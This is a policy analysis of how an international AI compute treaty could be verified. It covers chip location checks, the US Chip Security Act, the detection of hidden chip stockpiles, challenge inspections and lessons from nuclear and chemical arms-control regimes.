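| Method | Does it work on old chips? | Estimated readiness | Main weakness |
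|---|---|---|---|
| Physical counts | Yes | Now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Labour, and gaps between visits |
| Software location checks | Yes, if the chip has a secure key | Near-term, or 2–4 years according to Scher and Thiergart | The owner can disconnect the chip or steal its key |
| Network taps and power sensors | Yes, in some versions | Baker and colleagues list unsolved research problems and give no single date | They monitor only known chips |
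| Tamper-proof box that reports location | Yes, with physical access | 2–3 years including installation, according to Scher and Thiergart | Somebody has to find the chip first |
| Meters built into new chips | No | 1.5–4 years to develop and 4 more to spread widely, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Old chips stay in use |

Most of these dates are estimates for technology that nobody has tested against a determined government. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues said they knew of no significant progress on secure chip mechanisms since a report published the year before, and they still expected the best versions to take two to five years.

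*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that governance hardware needs to reveal tampering, as IAEA seals do, rather than make it impossible. By that standard, a numbered seal on a server may be more useful for now than new firmware inside it. The seal works on every model of chip, needs no internet connection and does not depend on a secret key that the owner might extract.

### The US Chip Security Act

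The United States may soon require location checks on some chips, to stop smuggling rather than to prepare for a treaty. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require the checks, in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, shortly after prosecutors announced charges in the Supermicro smuggling case. The bill would also require manufacturers to report credible information that someone had diverted their chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

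The act was not yet law on 5 December 2026, but its chances had improved. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill, the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the past half century, but it still had to vote on this one.

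In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply. They put nothing in writing, according to Infobae, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. However, The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the company said on 30 November that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its location tracking.

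The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would accept several forms of location verification: periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, timed signals from a trusted server, or certification by an American company that kept secure control of the chips. Because an inventory would count, exporters could apply the rule to old chips without changing the hardware.

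It is less clear whether they would have to. As introduced in the Senate, the bill gave the US Commerce Department 180 days to start requiring location verification before anyone exported a covered chip, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. The rule would therefore apply to some chips already sold. If a Malaysian company bought GPUs in 2024 and wanted to sell them to another Malaysian company after the rule took effect, it would first have to make their location verifiable. It would not have to do this if it kept them in the same data centre for its own use.

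Another provision, in the House bill, could cover chips exported before the act, depending on the final wording. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, it would let the Commerce Department verify the location and ownership of exported chips and keep a record of each one. Lawmakers have revised the bill several times, and the mid-2026 version in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* begins with an assessment of which mechanisms could verify chips reliably. Eastland reported that the act had changed little in the final negotiations, but leaders had yet to release the text.

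Under any of these versions, the act would leave out much of the stock a treaty would have to cover. It applies only to exports, so it would not cover the Pentagon's chips at home or the accelerators Huawei makes in China, and smugglers would ignore it. It would also only locate chips, not switch them off, although Foster plans to propose a stricter bill next year requiring advanced chips to have a valid licence to run.

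The act could still make a future baseline declaration easier to check. If the Commerce Department had a current record of American chips abroad, inspectors would know which ones had disappeared and roughly when. This would reduce the largest error in the accounting equation. China might not accept an American government database as evidence, so inspectors would also need to test a sample of its entries.

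## Could an undeclared stockpile be found?

Governments would probably find a hidden site with 100,000 H100e, and would have a good chance of finding one with 10,000 unless its owner worked hard to hide it. To find a site with fewer than about 1,000, they would depend mostly on informants and sales records. Chips in storage are hard to find in any quantity because they use no electricity and give off no heat. The chance of discovery grows with every year a stockpile stays hidden, but 10,000 H100e could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. A search is therefore much more likely to interrupt a long project than a single short training run.

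### Why the search is the weakest part

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any set of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under control. Governments then have to keep monitored sites from breaking the rules, make sure new chips go to monitored sites, and find existing undeclared chips. For each task, Koopmanschap and Barten look for a breaking point, the size of site at which the available methods stop working.

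They find no clear point at which verification would fail for monitored sites or new chips. Inspectors watch each declared chip individually, and if monitoring fails they can cut the power to the whole building. For new chips, the last resort is to halt production. Small quantities would be easier to steal in transit, but tracking would not suddenly fail at any particular size.

Inspectors searching for hidden chips have no such fallback, because they don't know which building to switch off. Smaller sites are harder to find because they look more like ordinary buildings, and there are far more buildings of that size to check. Better algorithms make this worse by letting the same work fit into a smaller site. At the threefold yearly pace cited earlier, a training project that needs 10,000 H100e today would need about 1,100 in two years.

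### What satellites can see

Cooling equipment is usually the best clue to a data centre in overhead images. A site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts (MW), nearly all of which turns into heat. It needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but commonly has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a relatively small building would stand out.

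The table sets Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis beside the ratings that Scher and colleagues give satellites and aircraft for checking on another country.

| Site (H100e) | Power | Koopmanschap and Barten, if nobody is hiding the site | Scher and colleagues' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Detectable | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable from its cooling equipment | Very useful |
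| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to tell from a hospital, hotel or supermarket | Somewhat useful |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive sign; it fits in a 12-metre container | No use |

The two assessments are close, although the second doesn't separate hidden sites from ordinary ones. Koopmanschap and Barten do, and their conclusion is less reassuring. They cannot rule out that an owner could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They also warn that nobody has studied concealment enough to narrow that range.

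The figure of 10,000 draws on a test of a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. With a sample of only four, a program that could find half of all small data centres would still miss every one about 6 percent of the time.

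Koopmanschap and Barten list their reliance on this single analysis as a limitation. In their view, it shows that detection is possible at 10,000 H100e but not what the smallest detectable site is, since intelligence agencies may have better methods. The test also had to use data centres that were already known, so it is little evidence of whether sites can be found when their owners are hiding them.

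False alarms could be a serious problem too. A program that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would produce 1,000 false alarms for every million buildings it examined. Analysts would have to use other evidence to rule out most of them before sending anyone to look.

Even a clear satellite image does not show how many chips are inside a building. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing infrastructure, argued in 2024 that the number and type of chips and the power they use are difficult to work out from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts that satellite cameras cannot see indoor hardware, but says they are useful for following construction and roughly estimating capacity. It examines xAI's Colossus site in Memphis and a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and finds that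 company announcements did not always match what was on the ground. Its guide to recognising data centres covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings without clear visual signs.

Public researchers have located only a minority of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search that begins with news, satellite images and earlier research, then adds permits and company disclosures. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the search had identified sites housing 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million chips, or about 3 million. The search covered only large sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that the many sites below 100 MW could together provide significant computing power.

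Epoch AI has traced far more chips to an owner than to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The bound seems too low for a government that can requisition chips. If a company bought 200,000 accelerators and the state secretly took half of them, sales records would still list the company as the owner, so those chips would not be counted as unaccounted for.

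### Electricity records

Utilities can help identify data centres because chips in constant use draw a steady load, while most commercial buildings use less electricity at night. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite cryptocurrency mines as a source of confusion. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 of them in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. The average mine could draw 75 MW, as much as a site with about 75,000 H100e.

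By one estimate, there are 335 to 1,325 known data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors could visit every site above 10 MW over a few years. Visiting every data centre above 0.1 MW would be much harder, and that count leaves out the millions of shops, cold stores and other businesses that use similar amounts of power.

Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about finding the sites that use the most power. They point out that hundreds of thousands of chips use as much power as a small city and need transmission lines that satellites can see. Under their plan, inspectors would visit every site with unusually high power consumption, including aluminium smelters and desalination plants, to check that nobody had converted one into a data centre.

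A state can photograph its rival from orbit without permission, but it needs access to the rival's airspace to fly a drone and the utility's cooperation to read the meters. In a dispute over a military stockpile, the suspected government may control both the airspace and the utility. Even so, satellite images and power records are more useful together, because a building that looks ordinary may have unusual electricity use.

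### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on the chips because hidden buildings are hard to find. They argue that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, and that chips are closer than buildings to the activity a treaty is meant to control. They also expect improvements in distributed training to let many data centres work as one, so finding the biggest buildings would not be enough. In a 2026 summary of their work, MIRI adds that many data centres don't train AI at all.

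This argument is persuasive for new chips, but the existing stock has already left the factories. Investigators may learn from the accounts described in the previous section that some of those chips are missing, but not which building to search. Scher and Thiergart themselves recommend watching both chips and data centres, with more emphasis on the chips.

Baker and colleagues note that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records of those components could reveal an undeclared site. They also suggest adapting the IAEA's practice of checking the design of nuclear plants. Inspectors would compare a declared data centre with its plans to make sure it had no hidden space for extra chips.

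### Chips in storage

Methods that detect heat or electricity use cannot find chips that are switched off. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a data centre under construction in Vineland, New Jersey. A drone photographed a 50 MW building with cooling equipment already installed on the roof, but the drone's thermal camera showed a uniformly cold surface because nobody had switched the site on. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring and so has a reason to promote it, but the physics is not in dispute.

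In Vineland, the cooling equipment was at least visible in ordinary photographs, but chips stored in a warehouse don't need cooling. The Federation of American Scientists advises analysts that a large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. This advice is useful for finding data centres but not for finding boxed chips. Searchers would have to rely on purchase records, delivery records and people who had handled the boxes.

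The owner cannot train anything with the chips until they are installed. Ten thousand H100e need about 10 MW of power, cooling equipment, a fast network and maintenance technicians. Searchers can look for each of these. If installation takes the three to six months assumed earlier for commercial chips, the preparations may last much longer than the first prohibited training run. Searchers will have less warning if a suitable building already exists.

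A stored reserve is therefore hardest to find while its chips are idle. This is less worrying if the treaty aims to prevent training, but the reserve still lets its owner abandon the treaty quickly. Rivals might have only a few months to notice the change, decide what it meant and act.

### Informants and financial records

A hidden programme would need electricians, cooling technicians, guards and suppliers as well as researchers, and any of them might talk. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for checking on another country at every size down to 16 H100e, far below what a satellite could detect. They reason that governments would sign a treaty this strict only if fear of AI were widespread, in which case some people inside a secret project would probably share it.

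That argument is reasonable but untested, and it is weaker for storage than for a working data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect fewer leaks from small sites because they employ fewer people and attract less attention. Scher and colleagues also rate whistleblowers only "somewhat useful" for finding chips at home, where the authorities have other sources. They rate whistleblowers higher for finding chips abroad, apparently because foreign inspectors would have few other sources, rather than because they are more confident that somebody would come forward.

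Nuclear inspectors have often needed outside help to find secret programs. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons after promising in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them. Routine IAEA inspections missed the secret work in six: Iran, Iraq, Libya, Syria, South Korea and Yugoslavia. In the seventh, North Korea, early inspections exposed the false plutonium declaration described in the previous section. The IAEA had designed its routine inspections mainly to check declared sites, so inspections that only checked declared chips could fail in a similar way.

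Spies, defectors and exiles exposed several programmes that inspectors had missed. The table includes the Soviet biological weapons programme, which a treaty banned without providing for inspections.

| Programme | How it came to light | Approximate time before exposure | Had it reached its goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 | 16 years | Yes, it had produced weapons for years |
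| Iraqi uranium enrichment | A defector and inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War | 9 years | No |
| Libyan uranium enrichment | Spying on its suppliers, and the seizure of a cargo in 2003 | 8 years | No |
| Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz | An exile group named the site in 2002 | 2 years of construction | No |
| Syrian reactor | Israeli intelligence, before an air strike in 2007 | 6 years of construction | No |

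Human sources or intelligence agencies contributed in all five cases, and four of the projects were unfinished when they were discovered. But the Soviet programme stayed largely hidden for well over a decade, even though it employed tens of thousands of people. Building a reactor or an enrichment plant takes years, whereas the owner of a legacy stockpile already has the most important equipment.

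We cannot calculate a success rate from these cases, because nobody can count the programmes that stayed secret. Baker thinks there have probably been few in the nuclear field. Governments often want rivals to know about their bombs, since a secret bomb deters nobody, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors did. The first reason applies less to chips, because a state that has hidden accelerators to train a model gains nothing by announcing them.

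Even heavy security does not always prevent leaks. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bomb, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb and information about enrichment. Most of them acted from political conviction, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. More recently, the press reported the American intelligence agencies' secret $9 billion chip request, mentioned earlier. China's press would be much less likely to publish such a story, so Beijing might learn more about Washington from leaks than Washington would about Beijing.

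*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap while flooding analysts with false information, so human sources with direct knowledge will matter more. The article also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where intelligence officers will meet their sources, which would make those sources harder to reach.

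Payment records could also help reveal a stockpile. At the price of $20,000 per H100e used earlier, 10,000 H100e would cost about $200 million, a purchase that auditors or bank staff might well remember. Financial records are more useful for exposing purchases made after a treaty begins, when there should be few innocent reasons to buy unregistered chips. Before the treaty, such a purchase was legal and looked like thousands of others. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare use financial intelligence, and they class it as a way to control new chips, not to find old ones.

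Scher and colleagues also propose monitoring the black market, including repair shops, and rate this as very useful for finding clusters of up to 10,000 H100e abroad. Owners of old chips need spare parts, and inspectors could ask who was buying those parts. Scher and colleagues do not rate sting operations abroad as very useful, because such operations would violate the other state's sovereignty.

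### Challenge inspections

Most tips and satellite images only give grounds for suspicion, so someone has to enter the building to check. A challenge inspection lets one party demand a visit to a suspected site at short notice. Inspectors can easily recognise a working data centre from inside, but a warehouse takes longer because they have to open boxes.

Not every arms treaty lets inspectors visit undeclared sites. Under the main nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, inspectors visited declared sites, and each side relied on its satellites and spies to find any others. After its failures in Iraq, the IAEA gained wider powers through agreements called Additional Protocols. These let inspectors visit many places related to nuclear work with 24 hours' notice and take environmental samples almost anywhere. A state that says it cannot open a location must make every reasonable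 effort to satisfy the agency another way, for example at a neighbouring site.

No state is known to have built or run a secret plant for making nuclear material while under an Additional Protocol. Baker calls the system nearly untested, since the lack of known cases may mean that states were deterred or that few tried. Inspectors did uncover some undeclared activity in Iran, where they found uranium particles at three sites. Other governments had told them about at least some of those sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency can also be slow to reach conclusions. In 2021 it was still evaluating whether undeclared activity existed in 60 of the 132 states with an Additional Protocol in force.

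Chip inspectors would learn less from visiting a neighbouring site, because chips leave no residue. They would need to enter the suspected building and watch its exits from the moment they announced the inspection.

Whether an inspection happens may depend on the voting rules. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The nuclear test ban treaty, which is not yet in force, would require 30 of 51 council members to approve one. The vetoes in Scher and colleagues' draft would make inspections least certain in the United States and China, the two countries with the most chips.

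Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have never used its challenge inspections, even though several have accused others of cheating. A government that demands one may have to reveal its sources, and it would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. The host can also keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. Ten thousand H100e could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, with more than a day to spare.

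### How the chances add up

A method that will probably fail this year may still succeed eventually. The formula for random checks in the previous section works for years too. If the chance of discovery is *p* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of discovery within *t* years is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ

If an undeclared stockpile had a 30 percent chance of being found each year, the chance of finding it would be 51 percent within two years and about 66 percent within three. The 30 percent figure is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real rate.

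| Chance each year | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% |

Several weak methods can together give a reasonable chance of detection. If satellites had a 10 percent chance of finding a stockpile in a given year, informants 15 percent and financial records 8 percent, the chance that at least one would find it that year would be about 30 percent. This assumes that the methods fail independently. Satellites and power meters would both miss chips in storage, so adding power meters to satellites would not make those chips easier to find.

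The chances of discovery in different years may not be independent either. Suppose half of all hidden stockpiles have a 60 percent chance of discovery each year and the other half are impossible to find. The average chance of discovery in the first year is still 30 percent, but after three years it reaches only 47 percent, rather than the 66 percent it would reach if the years were independent, and it can never exceed 50 percent. Ten years without a discovery would therefore be very little evidence against a well hidden stockpile, though it would be good evidence against a badly hidden one.

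### Would discovery come in time?

The owner can choose when to start training, so preventing a prohibited model requires finding the chips before the run ends. The next table applies the same formula to the training times calculated earlier. The last column assumes that chips in use are much easier to find, with a 90 percent chance of discovery over a full year.

| Training run | Stockpile (H100e) | Length | Chance of discovery during the run at 30% a year | At 90% a year |
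|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10,000 | 3 days | 0.3% | 2% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | 29 days | 3% | 17% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000 | 290 days | 25% | 84% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 10,000 | 8 years | 94% | Almost 100% |

Even the higher rate offers almost no protection against a three-day run. Inspectors would have to find the chips while they were in storage or during installation. If installation took six months and the 90 percent rate applied throughout, they would have a 68 percent chance of finding the site before training began. At the 30 percent rate, the chance would be 16 percent.

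Scher and colleagues staged their timetable so that the deadline for the smallest clusters in each group roughly matches the time those clusters would need to reach the limit. But a state hiding chips would ignore the timetable.

Seizing the chips after a late discovery would still prevent further training runs, but the owner could already have copied the finished model to other machines. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say what governments should do after detecting a stockpile, though the threat of a response is what would deter an owner who expected to finish the model before the chips were found.

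Projects that need years of experiments are much more likely to be discovered. The AI Futures Project estimates that the covert project in Plan A would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and a 30 percent yearly chance of discovery would compound to 97 percent over ten years. A search that would almost certainly miss a three-day run could therefore make a decade-long military programme very risky, unless the stockpile was one that no method could find.

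## Would militaries let inspectors in?

Armed forces have let foreign inspectors count the nuclear warheads on their missiles, so they could conceivably let inspectors count their AI chips. They would be much more reluctant to show anyone what the chips were computing. Warhead inspections were acceptable because they revealed little beyond the number of warheads. But the number of chips at a base does not show whether their owner has trained a prohibited model.

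### What a count gives away

If a state declares that a base has 50,000 H100e, its rivals learn how large a model it could train there and how quickly. The address gives them a target. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would also put the network connections on the register. These would suggest what the chips are for, because an owner who only wanted to run finished models would have little reason to pay for fast links between thousands of chips. Updates every 90 days would show how fast the stockpile was growing.

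A military can have as much reason to hide a small stock of chips as a large one. In the early 1930s, the British Admiralty opposed arms inspections partly because some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes a minister who worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". The American intelligence agencies' shortage of chips this spring was a similar secret until the press reported it.

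### The transparency–security trade-off

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that states seldom agree to limit arms, even though an arms race costs both sides so much, because inspectors who can see enough to rule out cheating can also see how to attack. Fear of cheating alone does not fully explain why agreements are so rare, since a state could prove its compliance by opening its territory to inspectors.

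Monitoring must therefore make cheating risky enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it has learned. If no level of access meets both requirements, no agreement is possible.

Coe and Vaynman put this into a model in which one state may arm secretly and the other watches. An agreement without inspections can hold if:

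δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side represents the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, G is how much better off the cheater would be after succeeding than after being punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side represents what the cheater stands to lose. S is the total value the agreement creates for both sides, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt before it succeeds. δ is the discount factor for future payoffs and is slightly below 1.

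If S = 10, G = 50, k = 1 and λ = 10 percent, and we ignore the discount, the temptation is worth 4. If satellites and spies have a 10 percent chance of detecting an attempt, the expected loss is only 1.9, so the state cheats. Inspections that raised the chance to 50 percent would raise the expected loss to 5.5, enough to deter cheating, provided the inspected state could accept what the inspectors learned.

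The same numbers show why fast training runs are a problem. If secret arming had a 90 percent chance of success in each period, the temptation would be worth 44, while the expected loss could never exceed 10 however good the inspections were. Coe and Vaynman assume that each period is short enough for the rival to react before much arming has happened, which is harder to assume when a training run takes three days.

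Their historical evidence includes Iraq. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to enter them, but he also lived there, guarded by the same security office that had concealed the weapons programmes. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. He obstructed inspections of these sites, and Washington took this as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

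Between the world wars, the powers limited battleships, which they could watch from outside, but never agreed to limit aircraft, because nobody could reliably tell a civilian aircraft industry from a military one without inspections. Accelerators are more like aircraft than battleships, since the same chips can do civilian and military work. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that governments could have banned all civilian and military motor vehicles, which would have been easier to verify but ruinous for the economy. Destroying every accelerator would also be easier to verify but would do similar economic harm.

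Other scholars put more of the blame on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that politics becomes so difficult because each side refuses the access that would satisfy the other's hawks. That is plausible, but the two causes are hard to separate when officials can cite security to protect a budget or hide incompetence.

### When better analysis makes access harder

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies this argument to AI. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must each declare any training run above a set size in advance and let the other monitor it. To check that a run stayed within its declared limits, a monitor might ask about the chips, their connections, their network traffic and the training work itself. The answers could also reveal how quickly the state can mobilise computing power,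 where its bottlenecks are and which sites support its armed forces.

New analysis tools may not ease this problem, even though they let inspectors learn more from less data. Daley argues that the tools that find a prohibited run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking compliance reports. A series of reports on total chip use could show the timing of a laboratory's experiments. Combined with satellite images, hiring records and publications, it might show when the next model was due. The host also has to worry about what its rival could learn from stored data with the tools available in ten years.

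Daley expects a vicious circle. A state that fears such inferences hands over less data, which leaves its rival less certain that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state use that uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the inspected state more fearful. A better monitoring system could therefore make an agreement less likely.

Governments decide how much uncertainty to accept partly on political grounds. In 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists did not set either number. The treaty the two governments signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones inspectors would have had to check.

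Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, is monitoring equipment that separates the answer about compliance from everything else and lets the host verify what it collected and kept. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley regards it as conjecture that this could work for large AI clusters against a hostile state. His vicious circle is also a conjecture, because he offers no measurements of how quickly leakage grows compared with detection. If detection grew much faster, better tools would help.

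### Counting warheads under covers

The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow came closest to solving the problem for weapons in active service. Under START, signed in 1991, inspectors checked only that a missile carried no more warheads than the maximum assigned to its type, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. New START, which replaced it in 2011, required each side to tell inspectors arriving at a base the actual number of warheads on every deployed missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads.

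The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the host could cover the warheads as long as their number remained obvious. Inspectors could examine up to ten missiles a year in this way. Once they named a base, the host had an hour to stop moving missiles out of it and to stop any work to add or remove warheads.

Sometimes the host said that an object on a missile was not a warhead at all. The treaty had a test for this that revealed almost nothing else. The host's staff measured the background level of neutrons, which nuclear warheads emit, and then took readings beside the object at a point the inspectors chose. The object passed if its average reading was no higher than:

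background + 4 × √background

With a background of 100 counts, for example, the limit was 140, and random variation would almost never push a non-nuclear object over it. Whichever side supplied the detector, the other could partly dismantle it beforehand to check that it worked as claimed. The inspectors could learn whether the object was nuclear without learning how it worked.

Chip inspectors could borrow some of these methods. A host could cover the labels on its racks but leave the chips countable, or let inspectors examine the monitoring equipment before use. But checking what the chips are used for would be harder than counting warheads. An operator can delete a computing job in seconds, whereas nobody can remove a warhead from a missile unnoticed in the hour before an inspection. Inspectors can also tell a warhead from a decoy by counting neutrons, and no known measurement distinguishes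 a prohibited training run from a weapons simulation as simply.

Inspectors can also lose access easily, as they did under New START. Both sides suspended inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and stopped sending data in 2023. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024. It thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number, but could not tell without declarations and inspections.

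A small excess of warheads under New START would hardly have changed the balance between the American and Russian arsenals, but a few thousand uncounted chips could defeat a low limit on AI training. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving American and Russian nuclear forces without binding limits for the first time in decades (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What's Next?*, 2026).

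### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the host of a challenge inspection more ways to protect itself. Under its rules on managed access, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, log off computers and restrict chemical tests to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings to enter instead of all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation.

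These rules suit a search for nerve agent better than a check on chips. An inspector can rule out nerve agent without reading any documents, but logging off the computers would hide what chip inspectors had come to check. The rules could still help with a search for undeclared clusters. A military could cover its radar equipment and lead inspectors through a suspected hall to show that it contained no accelerators. Since members have never used challenge inspections, nobody knows how well managed access would work when the host had something to hide.

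### Paragraph 14

Nuclear inspectors have a different arrangement for military secrets that lets material leave their supervision altogether. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to make nuclear weapons and requires inspections of their peaceful nuclear work, but it does not forbid military uses that involve no explosion, such as fuelling a submarine's reactor. Paragraph 14 of the standard inspection agreement therefore lets a state withdraw material from normal inspections while it is being used this way.

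The state has to explain the activity to the IAEA, report the quantity and composition of the material, and promise not to make weapons from it. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful work. When governments were drafting the paragraph, the IAEA's director general proposed that its board approve each arrangement. Governments rejected this, partly because they thought no country should be able to block a use that the treaty allowed (Mayhew 2023, *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards*).

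No state has concluded an arrangement under paragraph 14 in the more than fifty years since governments drafted it. Australia, Brazil and South Korea are in talks about nuclear-powered submarines, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA 'satisfied with the level of engagement' in first report* (November 2026). South Korea opened its talks in autumn 2026 and hopes to launch its first submarine in the mid-2030s. A Korean official told the newspaper that the main difficulty was keeping military secrets while letting the IAEA check that nobody had diverted any uranium.

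A compute treaty could copy the idea. A military would register its chips, withdraw some from monitoring for permitted work such as weapons simulation, and return them later. But checking that everything came back would tell inspectors less about chips than about uranium. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine program poses no proliferation concerns* reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, wants a technical way to confirm that the uranium aboard a submarine when it leaves harbour is still there when it returns. If all the uranium is there, nobody has made a bomb from it, but a military could return 10,000 chips after using them for a prohibited training run and keep the model.

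Governments have also exempted military AI from their first AI laws. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature the same year, excludes matters of national defence and does not require members to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

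These exclusions show what governments do by default, but they are weak evidence of what governments would do in a compute treaty. Both texts mainly protect people from harmful uses of AI, and EU law leaves national security to the member states anyway. Neither text tries to limit a rival's forces, and exempting the military from a treaty that did would defeat much of its purpose.

### Checking chips without seeing their work

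The least intrusive option is to count the chips without checking what they do. Inspectors could use the counts and seals described earlier while the host covered screens and cables. This would catch a military that was quietly adding chips, but it would not limit what the military did with its declared chips.

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to limit what chips can be used for without seeing what they run. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry the text that a finished model writes, but not the huge volumes of data that chips exchange during training. An army could therefore run an intelligence-analysis model in private. They think operators could do this with minor changes to existing technology and without showing anyone their code.

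Groups of 128 H100s would be too large for the institute's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because at the speed assumed earlier, one group working alone would reach it in about seven and a half months. Slow links would also severely hamper nuclear simulations, which need fast connections across the whole machine. The method would suit a military that mostly runs language models better than it would suit a weapons laboratory.

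Cryptography may eventually allow more. An article in Lawfare describes techniques by which a state could run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to a rival without revealing the data. Such a proof covers only the data the state enters, so inspectors would still have to check that the data accounted for every chip. Technical demonstrations are also still in their infancy and short of people and money, according to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a researcher's newsletter article.

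A military that wants chips only as a reserve could prove that they are switched off. Inspectors would disconnect the power, seal the racks and leave a camera or a power sensor that reported any change. This would expose no secret work, because the chips would be idle. The owner could also remove the network cables and store them at another site, much as navies had to take the guns off condemned battleships. Restarting the chips would then take longer, which would give other countries more warning. But the Pentagon is asking for billions of dollars' worth of chips because it wants to use them, so this method would cover only the chips it could spare.

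Location is an easier problem than workload. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres on sensitive military sites. Inspectors visiting a separate compound would see no missiles, radar or troop movements. The nuclear agreement with Iran used a similar separation. Coe and Vaynman point out that it provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of military bases, including those where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. That made the agreement safer for Iran but left a gap in what inspectors could see.

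The US Army plans to put data centres on two of its bases, Fort Bliss and Dugway Proving Ground, which could make them harder to inspect. Choosing sites off base before construction would cost far less than moving the data centres after a treaty, although a base offers guards and land that a commercial site may not.

### A capped military allowance

Negotiators could also let each state keep a fixed number of unmonitored military chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention's one-ton allowance for its most restricted chemicals is a precedent.

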